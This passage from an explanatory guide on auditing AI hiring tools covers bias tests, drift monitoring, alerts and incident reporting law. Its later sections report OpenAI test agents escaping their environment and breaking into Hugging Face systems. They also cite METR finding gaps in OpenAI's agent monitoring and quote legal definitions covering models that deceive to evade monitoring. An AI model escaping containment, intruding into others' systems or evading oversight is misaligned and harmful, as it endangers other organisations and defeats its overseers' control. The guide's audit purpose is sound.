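|---|---|---|
| Group data, or the method used to infer it | Count the missing answers, and compare inferred groups with what a sample of applicants say about themselves | How people who gave no answer fared |
| Results for combined groups | Recalculate them from the counts | Whether a low figure for a few people reflects chance |
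| Treatment of small groups | Compare the exclusions with a rule written before the test | How the tool treats the excluded people |
| Fixes tried | Re-run the chosen fix on applications the vendor has not used | Whether the fix will survive the next update |
| Trade-off decision | Check the date, the options considered and the owner's approval | Whether the owner chose well |

Inferred groups need the closest check, since the ICO found that recruitment tools guessed ethnicity from names too inaccurately to monitor bias.

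The auditor should ask for every fix the vendor tried, including the failures, because the best of many attempts may have a better ratio only by chance. Some fixes also create legal problems. A lower cut-off score for group B would quickly raise the ratio, but US law forbids employers from setting different cut-offs by race or sex.

The system owner should decide whether a bias fix is worth the loss in precision, and a dated record should give the reasons. For example, a fix might raise the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.82 but lower precision from 80% to 77%. The head of recruitment might accept the extra wasted interviews or reject the fix. If no record exists, the vendor's engineers probably made the decision by default when they chose what to optimise.

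### Paired CVs for language models

If a screening tool runs on a language model, an auditor can test directly whether a name changes the result. The auditor makes two copies of a CV, gives them names that people associate with different groups, and submits both. Because the auditor assigns the names, the test needs no personal data about real applicants.

Suppose the auditor submits 500 pairs, and the tool gives both copies the same result in 460. In 28 of the other 40 pairs, it recommends only the copy with the group A name, and in 12 it recommends only the copy with the group B name. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The net effect is 16 pairs in 500, or 3.2 percentage points. The gap between the groups' actual selection rates is 8.3 points, so the auditor would have to look for other causes as well.

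*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes a much larger test, with 6,006 real job postings and four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, or 24,024 Black–White pairs. The researchers matched the candidates' schools and past employers to the job's area and industry. They then varied gender as well, which added 48,048 comparisons.

Scoring a copy of a CV without a name can reveal effects that comparing two named copies would miss. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored a CV lower when it had a name, and others scored it higher. One version of Gemini gave an underqualified candidate a lower score under both male and female names, and a version of Claude gave a well-qualified human resources candidate a higher score under both. Comparing only men with women might have shown no difference in either case. Other effects appeared for only one group and one CV. Companies have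 since released newer models, so these results may no longer hold, but they are a good reason to test the exact version in use on CVs for the employer's own jobs.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) warns that, in audits of this kind, the test itself affects the results about as much as demographic bias does. An auditor should therefore repeat the pairs with several wordings of the instructions and report all the results. Submitting some CVs twice is also worthwhile, because it shows how often the tool gives different results for the same CV.

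A tool will pass every name test if the vendor deletes names before scoring, but it may still mark down applicants for a women's college, a postcode or a career gap. Names can also suggest social class or age, so a difference in scores may not be due to race alone. An auditor needs both the paired test, which measures the effect of one cue, and the impact ratio, which measures how real applicants fare with all their differences.

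### Whether to collect sensitive data

Calculating an impact ratio for real applicants requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Civil rights advocates and many researchers want employers to collect this information. Gerchick and colleagues quote earlier research that organisations "cannot address demographic disparities that they cannot see". Without group data, nobody could have calculated the employer's ratio of 0.75, and a rejected applicant would have had little chance of discovering the disparity.

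The objections are serious too. A database of applicants' ethnicity, health or religion would do real harm if someone stole it, and UK and EU law gives such data special protection. The people it is meant to protect may have good reasons not to trust an employer with it. *Null Compliance* cites behavioural research in which equal-opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. In other research, they increased discrimination when they persuaded people to reveal information that biased recruiters then used. The ICO's case of a vendor that let recruiters filter candidates by inferred characteristics shows that the risk of misuse is real.

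Much of that harm depends on recruiters seeing the answers. An employer can ask applicants on a separate, voluntary form, keep the answers away from recruiters and the tool, and give the auditor coded records without names. This seems better than guessing people's groups or not measuring at all, at least for a tool that screens thousands of people. However, some applicants will decline to answer, and the employer must then report how much the missing answers could change the ratio.

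For an employer with 50 applicants a year, the case for collection is much weaker. The groups would be too small for a useful ratio, and coded records might still identify individuals. Such an employer would learn more from paired CVs, with less risk to its applicants.

Deciding how long to keep the answers is also difficult. If the employer deletes them after each audit and keeps only the totals, a thief can steal less. But a later auditor couldn't recalculate the ratio from individual records, or check a combination of groups that the first auditor didn't consider.

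## How performance is monitored against thresholds

An accuracy or bias test describes one version of a tool on one set of applicants, and both may have changed a month later. Monitoring is meant to catch such changes. Somebody measures a quantity and compares it with a threshold chosen in advance. If the quantity crosses the threshold, a responsible person receives an alert and acts on it.

| Link | How it can break | Evidence for the auditor |
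|---|---|---|
| Measure | The chart omits applications that the tool failed to read | The calculation, and a count from another source |
| Threshold | Nobody chose one, or somebody raised it after an alert | The value, its date and the reason for it |
| Alert | The software emails a recruiter who left in May | The alert history and delivery records |
| Responsible person | The recipient cannot pause the tool | A named owner and a deputy, with the authority to act |
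| Action | The recipient closes the alert without looking | A dated note of what the person checked and did |

The control fails if any one step fails. If the alert about the rise from 30% to 40% went to the recruiter who left, nobody at the employer learned of the change, even though the measurement and the threshold both worked. If an employer only measures performance, managers may find the dashboard useful, but an auditor can't count it as a control because nobody has to act when the numbers change.

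The later steps in monitoring are usually the weaker ones. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software now does much of the observing and alerting, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating problems and responding. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, records a participant's complaint that it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. That is one practitioner's opinion, but an auditor can easily check whether a company has such a plan by asking to see it.

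### Inputs, outputs and the relation between them

GAO distinguishes data drift from model drift. Data drift is a change in the statistical properties of the live inputs compared with the training data, such as when a wave of graduates applies in September. Model drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs. For example, the same CV might get a different score after the vendor's update.

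The share of applicants recommended is the output that the employer can see most easily. A rise in that share could come from either kind of drift. To find out which, the auditor can run June's applications through the new version. If it recommends 40% of them, the update explains the rise. If it still recommends 30%, the applicants have probably changed.

Sometimes the right answer changes while the CVs and the tool stay the same, which researchers call concept drift. Suppose the employer automates its warehouse and now needs technicians instead of packers. The same people apply, the tool scores them as before, and every chart looks normal, but many of the recommendations are now wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), an earlier literature review, divides the methods for detecting concept drift into those that track the error rate, which require the right answers, and those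 that compare distributions, which don't but may flag shifts that do no harm to performance. Comparing distributions would flag nothing in the warehouse case, so the employer needs somebody to tell the tool's owner when a job changes.

### The stability index and the control limits

The population stability index is a common measure of drift, particularly in banking. It compares the share of cases in each score band before and after a change:

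PSI = sum of (new − old) × ln(new / old)

The CV-screening tool sorts applicants into three bands and recommends those in the top one.

| Score band | Before the update | After the update | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 30% | −0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.40) = 0.029 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 30% | 40% | 0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.30) = 0.029 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.058 |

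*Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) reports that, by custom, an index below 0.10 means "little shift" and one above 0.25 means "significant shift, action required". An employer that used these thresholds would have received no alert about the update.

Control limits give a very different result. If the tool's true rate is 30%, chance alone should almost always keep the month's figure within three standard errors of it:

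0.30 ± 3 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 10,000) = 28.6% to 31.4%

The new figure of 40% is about 22 standard errors above the old one. The tool now recommends 1,000 more people a month, 800 of them unsuitable by the panel's judgement. If the extra people all came from the low band, the share recommended could have risen to about 43% before the index reached 0.1.

The two methods disagree because they measure different things. The index measures the size of a shift across all the bands, and the limits measure whether chance could explain a change in one number. Yurdakul points out that people use the customary index values without reference to error rates. If nothing has changed, the index still averages roughly

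(number of bands − 1) × (1 / old cases + 1 / new cases)

With three bands and 10,000 applications in each of two months, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.0004, so 0.058 is over 100 times what chance would produce. But an employer that compares 50 new applicants with 10,000 old ones, in ten bands, should expect an index of about 0.18 even if nothing has changed. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for banks, that the usual approach calls for a new model too often with small samples and not often enough with large ones.

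Small samples can cause frequent false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a data set about people's incomes, drawing each day's records from the same population so that any alarm would be false. With an alarm level of 0.2, the stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on 29 days with 100. With 250 or more, there were almost no false alarms. The experiment used one data set with 14 variables, so the number of records needed to avoid most false alarms will differ elsewhere.

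### Choosing a threshold

Control limits are not always better, because a change in the mix of applicants can cause a false alarm. The tool recommends 40% of warehouse applicants and 20% of office applicants, and each job normally attracts half of the applications. If warehouse applications rise to 6,000 one month and office applications fall to 4,000, the tool will recommend 32% of all applicants. That is outside the limits, although the tool assesses applicants exactly as before. Separate limits for each job would avoid this false alarm.

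The employer can use statistics to check whether a change is real, but has to judge whether it matters from the decision the tool supports. For example, if its managers can interview at most 3,300 people a month, 33% is a sensible threshold. If its main worry is overlooking good applicants, it should also set a lower limit and monitor the miss rate. An auditor should give more weight to a 33% threshold justified in this way than to the software's default of 0.1.

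GAO asks agencies to document the range of drift they accept and to base that range on the system's purpose and risks. Its auditors collect the documents that explain how the agency set the range. A one-sentence explanation may be enough, provided the agency wrote it before the results came in.

GAO also wants the frequency of checks to reflect the harm a wrong output could do. It notes that a system for detecting phishing needs more frequent checks than one that recognises objects, because criminals change their tactics quickly. For the CV-screening tool, a monthly check could let the new version score 10,000 people before anyone noticed a problem. Daily checks would cover about 333 applications each and need wider limits, of 22.5% to 37.5%, but a version that recommends 40% of applicants would still have about a four in five chance of crossing them on its first day. Chance alone would trigger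 a false alarm about once a year.

The employer must also choose what to compare each month with. If the software compares each month with the one before, the update triggers one alert, and later months are then compared with 40%. A slower change may trigger no alert, because a share that rises by half a point a month goes from 30% to 40% in 20 months without any single month looking unusual. The auditor should look for a fixed baseline and a record of every time somebody reset it.

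### Records of alerts, overrides and versions

The alert history should list every alert, including dismissed ones. For each alert, the auditor looks for when it arrived, who handled it, what that person checked and what changed as a result. GAO also has auditors ask whether the corrective action affected the system's performance, because someone can close a ticket without fixing the problem.

An empty alert history is ambiguous, since it could mean that nothing went wrong or that the alarm was off.

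Changes to thresholds deserve the same scrutiny as changes to the tool. Suppose the employer raised its limit from 33% to 42% two days after the update. There may be a good reason, such as extra managers to conduct interviews, but the employer should have recorded it, and the owner should have approved the change. The auditor can compare the dates of threshold changes with those of alerts and ask about any change made close to an alert.

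The override rate is the share of the tool's results that people reverse. A low rate can mean that people are not checking the results, though the vendor may present it as a sign of quality. If recruiters turn down only 30 of the 3,000 people the tool recommends, when the panel considered 600 of the 3,000 unsuitable, the 1% rate suggests that recruiters are accepting the recommendations without reading the CVs. After the update, the panel would consider 1,400 of 4,000 unsuitable, so the override rate should have risen sharply if recruiters were checking properly. If it stayed at 1%, the human check was not working. The auditor should also compare recruiters with each other, because an average can hide one who reverses a third of the results and nine who reverse none.

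Finally, the auditor needs a dated history of the model, the prompts and other instructions, and settings such as the cut-off score. A tool built on a language model has at least two relevant version numbers, one for the vendor's tool and one for the underlying model, and the model's version can change while the tool's stays the same.

### Replaying past data and injecting faults

An auditor can test the alarm without waiting for a real failure. In a replay, the auditor takes the stored scores from the months around the update and runs them through the monitoring software with the thresholds that applied at the time. For the CV-screening tool, there are three likely results:

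- The replay produces an alert and the history contains a matching one. The auditor can then examine the response.
- The replay produces an alert but the history has none. The alarm was probably off, or somebody has changed the software since.
- The replay produces no alert. The threshold was too loose to catch a change of this size, as the customary index level would have been.

A replay depends on a complete log and tests only the measurement and the threshold. To test the rest of the chain, the auditor injects a known fault and watches what people do. The auditor agrees on the test with a senior manager but doesn't warn the person who should receive the alert. The auditor puts the false data into a copy of the monitoring feed so that the data cannot affect any real applicant.

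A good test includes more than one fault. The obvious one is a day on which the tool recommends 40% of applicants. Another is a day with no data, because some software treats a broken feed as a day without problems. The auditor could also keep the overall share at 30% while widening the gap between the groups' results. If the tool recommends 2,200 people from group A and 800 from group B, the total is still 3,000 and the score bands may not have changed, but the impact ratio has fallen from 0.75 to 0.55. An employer that monitors only totals would receive no alert.

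For each fault, the auditor records whether an alert appeared, how long it took to reach the right person and whether that person did what the plan requires. Singh's experiment shows why tests need real changes. One of the five detectors missed nearly every change that Singh introduced, but because it rarely gave a false alarm, it would have looked like the best of them in a month with few changes.

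Injected faults show that the monitoring can catch the problems the auditor thought of. They are weaker evidence about problems nobody has imagined.

### Controlling vendor updates

Monitoring detects a bad update only after the tool has scored some applicants, while change control is meant to detect it earlier. When the vendor announces a new version, the employer can score the same applications with both versions for a week, giving about 2,300 comparisons, while recruiters use only the old version's results. In this case, the employer would have seen that the new version recommended many more people, and could have raised the cut-off score or refused the update.

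The auditor looks for a record of this comparison, including how much change the employer had decided to accept, and checks its date against the day the new version went live. The employer should also have kept a way to restore the old version and watched the results more closely for the first few weeks.

Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe named rapid releases by vendors as a barrier to monitoring. Before a new feature went live, one participant wanted to be sure that the organisation could monitor it and that it complied with policy. A week of parallel scoring for each update isn't realistic if the vendor releases one every few days. The employer could instead keep a fixed set of a few hundred CVs, score them automatically after each release, and run the full comparison only when the results change by more than an agreed amount. The employer would need to replace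 the CVs occasionally, because the vendor may start to tune the tool to them.

### When outcomes arrive months later

If the employer judges new staff after six months, the results of the June update will not appear until at least December, by which time the tool will have scored another 60,000 people.

In the meantime, the employer has to rely on indirect signs, which researchers have tried to make more informative. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that raises an alarm based on how much several predictive models disagree. The paper reports few false alarms from harmless shifts in the data, in tests on standard data sets and a large set of hospital records. The method is promising for a vendor with skilled staff, but few employers could run it on a tool they have bought.

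A simpler check is to have a panel of recruiters label a random sample of CVs every month, but a small sample can miss a drop in accuracy. With 100 CVs and an expected accuracy of 90%, only a result below about 84% is clearly worse than expected. The update reduced accuracy to 84%, so one month's sample would miss the drop about half the time. A sample of 385 CVs would probably catch it.

Once the real outcomes are known, the auditor should check whether the indirect signs predicted them. If hires made in months with alerts turned out no worse than hires made in other months, the employer is monitoring the wrong signs.

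### Alerts that staff ignore

Suppose the employer checks 50 measures every day, and each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. The employer would get about 180 false alarms a year. If the tool had two real faults in that time and each triggered one alert, about 99% of the alerts would be false.

The owner accepted thresholds that made ignoring alerts a reasonable habit, so it would be unfair to blame the staff. The auditor can detect the habit from response times, the share of alerts closed without a note, and the list of muted alerts.

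Fewer and looser thresholds would help, but they would also let more real problems through, as Singh's results illustrate. Most employers would do better to sort measures by the action an alert would prompt. If nobody can name one, the measure belongs on a dashboard without an alert. The few measures that would lead somebody to pause the tool should each have their own alert, and the auditor can concentrate on those.

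### Agents whose tasks keep changing

Thresholds based on past behavior are less reliable for an AI agent, because its normal behavior changes when people give it new tasks. Suppose the employer starts using an agent to schedule interviews, and by autumn recruiters also ask it to collect references and draft job offers. It now sends twice as many emails per applicant. The increase could come from a fault or from the new work, and comparing it with the old baseline isn't enough to tell which.

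The employer needs to monitor the agent's steps as well as its final answers. Naveed and colleagues note that a correct answer can conceal unsafe actions, loops and unnecessary use of tools. Some limits make sense for every task. For example, the agent should never email an applicant's details outside the company without approval, so one such email should trigger an alert. The employer can also set a separate baseline for each type of task, and repeat the same few test tasks every week to see whether the agent's behaviour has changed. The weekly tests are of little use for judging work that recruiters have only just devised, so a person may have to review a sample of it by hand.

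The auditor must also establish what share of the agent's activity is monitored, since unmonitored actions can't trigger alerts. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a review published in October by the AI evaluation group METR, found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI responded that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not verified this, according to *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (Collins, 2026).

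Research offers limited help in choosing a monitoring product, whether for agents or other systems. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from non-academic sources and vendors' claims. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a test that injects a fault into the employer's own system than to the software's reputation.

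### Post-market monitoring under Article 72

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale, with effort proportionate to the risks. Providers must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, this includes analysing how the system interacts with other AI systems.

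The provider also needs a written monitoring plan as part of the technical file. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the binding template with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the high-risk requirements start to apply to recruitment tools, so vendors that wait for the template will have little time to use it.

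Article 72 sets no thresholds and doesn't specify how often to check performance. An auditor can use it to ask whether the vendor has a monitoring plan and follows it, but must look in the plan for the thresholds and the schedule. The vendor also depends on its customers for much of the data, because it can see the scores but only the employer knows whom it hired and how they performed. Under the Act, deployers "may" provide this data, so an auditor should check what the contract requires the employer to send and whether the vendor has ever used it.

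A vendor's monitoring may also miss a problem at one customer. If the tool gets worse for this employer's warehouse jobs but better for other customers, the vendor's average could still improve, so the employer also needs its own thresholds.

### Model-risk guidance for banks

US banks have had guidance on these questions since 2011, when the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, a letter on the risks of relying on models. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it in April. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other banking agencies, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

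SR 26-2 describes how a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened, and considers adjusting or rebuilding the model if the results persistently fall outside performance thresholds that the bank chooses. An effective monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems that arise before or after the bank approves the model. The guidance also applies these principles to vendors' models, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. This is a useful precedent for an employer told that it can't monitor a tool it didn't build.

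Auditors can also borrow the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults in a model, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. An auditor can look for a case where such a challenge changed a model or a threshold. If there has never been one, the reviewers may lack the standing.

The Federal Reserve states that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it, although supervisors can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance defines model risk in terms of financial harm, so a bank could follow it closely and pay little attention to how a hiring tool treats applicants. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to request information on AI models,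 including these two kinds. Until they issue more specific guidance, an auditor can apply SR 26-2 to a bank's AI agent only if the bank's own policy extends its principles to agents.

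## How failures are handled

When an alert turns out to be real, somebody has to limit the harm, repair it and keep the failure from happening again. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or broke a rule set for it. If recruiters used the updated CV-screening tool before anyone at the employer had approved it, that was an incident even if no applicant was harmed.

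### What counts as an incident

Employers can easily confuse incidents with four other things:

- An ordinary error is a mistake within the rate that the system owner accepted in advance. Before the update, the tool missed 400 suitable applicants a month. Each of them lost a chance of an interview, but 400 log entries a month would bury everything else. The same misses become an incident if they exceed the accepted rate or share a cause, such as a file format that the tool can't read.
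- A near miss is a failure that somebody catches before it does harm, for example during a week of parallel scoring. It counts as an incident under the definition above, but an employer's own definition may leave it out.
- A security breach is unauthorised access to a system or its data. A thief who copies CVs from the vendor's server commits a breach, but the tool itself may have worked properly throughout.
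- A complaint is a person's statement that something went wrong. It may be mistaken, and many incidents produce no complaints because rejected applicants rarely learn why the employer turned them down.

An auditee's log can contain only events that meet its definition of an incident. Suppose the employer's policy defines an incident as any outage of more than an hour. Staff could follow this policy and never record the update, because the tool was available all month. The auditor should therefore read the definition before the log and test it against a few known events. If the definition excludes the update, the auditor should report a flaw in the control's design.

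### The response and its records

| Step | Record it should leave |
|---|---|
| Detect | When the failure began, when somebody noticed it, and how |
| Classify | The severity, the reason for it, and who decided |
| Contain | What the owner paused or restored, and when this took effect |
| Notify | The messages themselves, with recipients and times |
| Correct | The people affected, and what the employer did for each |
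| Find the cause | The evidence examined, and the causes that staff ruled out |
| Prevent recurrence | The change, the person responsible, the deadline and the result of a later test |

These steps overlap in practice. Staff often have to contain a failure before they understand it, and may change its severity rating as they learn more. The log should keep the earlier rating, because an auditor will want to know why somebody downgraded an incident from "high" to "low".

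Containment can also destroy evidence. If the vendor overwrites the faulty version with the old one, nobody can later run the faulty version to find out what went wrong. The vendor should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version, its settings and its logs.

### The vendor's update as an incident

Suppose the employer checks the share of applicants recommended only once a month, and responds to the update as follows:

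| Day | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor installs the new version | The vendor's release history |
| 31 | The monthly check shows 40%, and the head of recruitment receives an alert | The alert history |
| 32 | Staff score stored applications with both versions and trace the rise to the update | The scores from both versions |
| 33 | The vendor restores the old version, and the head of recruitment tells the hiring managers | Version numbers in the tool's log, and the email |
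| 40 | The head of recruitment tells the directors | The minutes |
| 47 | Recruiters finish reviewing the affected applicants | A list of names and outcomes |

The employer could truthfully report that it contained the incident within two days of detecting it, but the new version had been running for 32 days and had scored more than 10,000 applications. The auditor should report both periods and ask why hiring managers heard nothing until day 33, since they may have spent two more days inviting people from a list that the head of recruitment already doubted.

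The hardest part is working out which applicants to review. The tool recommended 1,000 more people than usual in the first month, but that is a net figure. If staff ran the month's 10,000 applications through the old version, they might find that it recommends 3,000 people, only 2,700 of whom the new version also recommended. The new version, which recommended 4,000 people in total, would then have added 1,300 and dropped 300.

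If the panel of recruiters would consider 100 of those 300 applicants suitable, then 100 good applicants lost a recommendation because of the update. An employer that reviewed only the extra recommendations would never find them. At five minutes per CV, reading all 300 takes 25 hours.

Some of the people the tool recommended may also need a review. If managers could interview only 3,300 of the 4,000, the other 700 may have lost their places to unsuitable applicants. For each affected person, the log should record whether the employer offered an interview, confirmed the rejection or found that the vacancy had gone. In the last case, it should also record that the employer can't fully correct the harm.

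### Testing the response

An auditor can compare response times across a sample of incidents, or across all of them if there are few. Where possible, the times should come from systems other than the incident log, because the person who handled the incident may have filled in the log from memory a week later. The auditor most needs to understand the slowest responses, which an average can hide. If staff contained nine incidents in one day each and a tenth in 40 days, the median would still be one day.

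The auditor checks that the vendor's fix is in the version now in use. To see whether it worked, the auditor re-runs the inputs that failed and some similar ones, since a developer may have repaired the tool for one CV without repairing the underlying fault. The auditor then looks through later incidents for the same cause.

A rollback drill tests whether staff can restore an earlier version. The auditor watches and times them as they do this on a test copy, then has the restored version score 100 stored CVs and checks whether the scores match the originals. The drill is more informative if the employee who knows the system best is absent, because a real incident could happen while that person is on holiday. It may reveal that the vendor has deleted the old version or that the old version can't read the current data. It can't show whether the head of recruitment would order a rollback while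 managers were pressing for candidates.

### Comparing the log with complaints

To test whether the log is complete, the auditor starts from records that other people keep: complaints, support tickets, press reports and, if the vendor will share them, notices to its other customers.

Suppose the auditor finds 12 complaints in a year that each describe a separate incident under the employer's own definition, but only nine match an entry in the log. The auditor should look into each of the other three. Perhaps a recruiter settled one by phone, and the support team filed the other two as general questions. The employer would fix the first problem by training recruiters and the second by changing how it sorts complaints.

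The auditor also checks the log entries against the complaints. If six of the log's 15 entries have no matching complaint, staff may have found those problems themselves, in which case an alert or a ticket should exist. An entry with no other record may have the wrong date or duplicate another entry, and either error would distort the response times.

The two lists contain 18 different incidents between them. A method that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of how many there were in total:

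total = complaints × log entries / matches = 12 × 15 / 9 = 20

This suggests that about two incidents appear in neither list. The method assumes that a complaint doesn't make a log entry more likely, but staff often log an incident because somebody complained, so the true total is probably higher than 20.

### A log with no incidents

An empty incident log, like an empty alert history, is ambiguous because staff may have failed to notice a problem or record it. A tool that scores 120,000 applications a year will almost certainly produce some near misses. If the employer's definition of an incident includes them, a year without entries more likely reflects poor recording than good performance.

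Even a complete log with no entries is only limited evidence of a low incident rate. If incidents happen independently at an average rate of three a year, the chance of a year with none is e⁻³, or about 5%, so a clean year gives 95% confidence only that the underlying rate is below about three a year. The auditor can say that the employer recorded no incidents and that a search of complaints and tickets found none, but an empty log can't support the stronger claim that the tool had no incidents.

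### Legal reporting deadlines

Laws in the EU and three US states set deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents. The reporting periods start at different moments, so the auditor needs a record of what the company knew and when.

| Law | Main deadline | Shorter deadlines | What starts the period | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools |
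| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California | The developer determines that an incident happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident happened | 1 January 2027 |

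The EU deadlines set the latest time a provider can report. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, which reproduces the amended text, the provider must report immediately once it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

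Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so an auditor who examines the vendor before December 2027 can check whether it is ready to report incidents, but not whether it has met a reporting deadline.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, given in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The last category is the most relevant to hiring. The extra recommendations would probably not qualify by themselves, but if most of the 300 dropped applicants belonged to group B, the vendor would have to consider whether the update had caused unlawful discrimination. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warns that the threshold for "serious" is difficult to apply uniformly,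 so the auditor should look for the vendor's written reasons as well as its decision.

The employer can't leave all of this to the vendor. If a deployer can't reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer, according to the law firm Freshfields. The employer therefore needs a record of when it contacted the vendor and when the vendor replied.

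The three state laws apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A typical vendor of CV-screening tools is outside their scope, even if its supplier is not. The legal texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, share one definition of a "critical safety incident". It has four parts:

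- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in specified ways;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

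Illinois passed its law most recently. The governor signed it in July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In all three states, the 24-hour notice goes to a suitable authority, such as the police, which may not be the office that receives ordinary reports.

The auditor can check a developer's reports against the first internal message about each incident. If an engineer in New York described the facts on a Monday morning but the company didn't formally "determine" that an incident had happened until Friday, the company may already have missed its deadline. California's rule would have given the same company 15 days from discovering the incident, though the two sides could argue about what "discovering" means.

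### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It said that an autonomous agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company didn't yet know which model was responsible. It had told the police and was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

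OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible for the intrusion. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI took about ten days after the intrusion to tell Hugging Face.

Both companies later added to their initial reports. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and the next day it named outside reviewers. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, then corrected the duration of the attack, the description of the datasets and the role of a third party. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach describes these changes and considers the first notice appropriately cautious. Such corrections are normal, but an auditor needs the earlier versions to see what each company knew at the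 time.

A fuller account followed on 26 August in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), along with a report from METR. A technical report from OpenAI describes unexpected agent behaviour in the test environment in May and another problem in early July that led to an outage. It also includes a plan to centralise the company's incident response.

An auditor with access to both companies could check several of these statements:

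| Statement | Check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally | Find the first alert or message, and compare its time with the time OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| Agents behaved unexpectedly in May | Look for a log entry from May, its severity and the person who received it |
| OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model and restricted access to it | Read the access records, and ask a researcher to try to open it |
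| OpenAI would notify the owners of the other services | Match each of the four accounts to a dated notice |
| Hugging Face improved its alerts so that they reach a responder within minutes on any day | Send a test alert on a Sunday |

The checks on the May events matter most for prevention. If staff logged those events as minor faults, nobody may have asked what the agents could do next. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, examined only 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the May events. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well the company had responded. Their report is therefore evidence about how the models behaved, but it does not show that OpenAI responded well.

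California's emergency services office told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had said in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three state laws arguably failed to cover it. Three of the four parts of SB 53's definition require actual harm of a kind that didn't happen here. The fourth requires both deception and evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk, and they thought the higher risk was harder to establish.

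A developer that logged only the incidents SB 53 requires it to report could therefore have had an empty log for July 2026, even though its agents broke into another company that month. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Even a mandatory report would have contained little detail. The state laws require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, while Hugging Face's own report ran to 23 pages, according to Fortune (2026). An auditor should treat a state filing as evidence that a company gave notice on time, and use other sources to find out what happened.

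### Whether mandatory reporting discourages frank records

If an engineer writes in an incident log that a model "deceived us to avoid monitoring", that sentence could, from January, help start a 72-hour reporting period in New York, and a lawyer could later quote it in court. The engineer's manager might therefore prefer "unexpected behaviour". If enough managers choose vaguer wording, the government still receives its reports, but the company's records become less useful for finding causes.

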